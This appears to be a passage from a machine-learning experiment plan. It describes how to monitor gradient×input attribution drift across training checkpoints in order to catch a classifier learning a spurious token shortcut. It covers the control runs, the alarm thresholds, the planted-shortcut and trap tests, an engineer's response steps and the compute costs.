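| Control runs | 39, each with a new seed and a random 20,000 sentences from the checked pool |
| Threshold | At each checkpoint, subtract the mean drift of 20 control runs and divide by their standard deviation; set the alarm at the highest value that any of the other 19 reaches |
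| Explainer checks | Explaining one checkpoint twice gives a drift below 0.001; the average cosine similarity to a network with random weights is between −0.1 and 0.1; one control run is repeated with the same seed |
| Planted shortcut | 10 runs in which 80 per cent of positive sentences contain a rare token from step 900; the alarm must go off in at least 8 |
| Trap | 10 runs in which the same token appears in 40 per cent of all sentences from step 900, whatever their label; the alarm may go off in at most 2 |
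| Cheaper signals | Average change in probability on the same probes; accuracy on 300 other sentences with conflicting cues; thresholds from the same control runs |
| Condition for using attributions | In at least 6 of the 10 runs with the shortcut, their alarm comes at least one checkpoint before both cheaper signals |
| Final model | The checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, whatever its drift |

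If the alarm goes off, the training program pauses and one engineer, named in advance, takes these steps:

1. Explain the checkpoint again, to rule out a software fault.
2. Run occlusion on the same probes, and compare its drift with that of the 19 control runs at the same step.
3. List the ten tokens whose importance has grown most, and insert each one that expresses no opinion into 200 reserved sentences.
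4. If any of these tokens changes the answer in more than 10 per cent of the sentences, return to the last checkpoint before the alarm, remove the shortcut from the data and continue from there.
5. If none does, record the alarm as unconfirmed and resume training.

The threshold gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over a whole run if the new sentences resemble the checked ones. If they come from a different website, their style alone may set off the alarm. The plan also fails if the checked pool contains the same shortcut, because the control runs will have learned it too and the noise floor will include its effect.

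The plan requires 61 training runs, including the real one and the repeated control run. Each takes 60,000 passes for training and 10,000 for gradient×input, so the first monitored run requires about 70 times as much computation as training alone. Later runs can reuse the controls if the training settings stay the same, which reduces the extra computation to about 17 per cent when there is no alarm.
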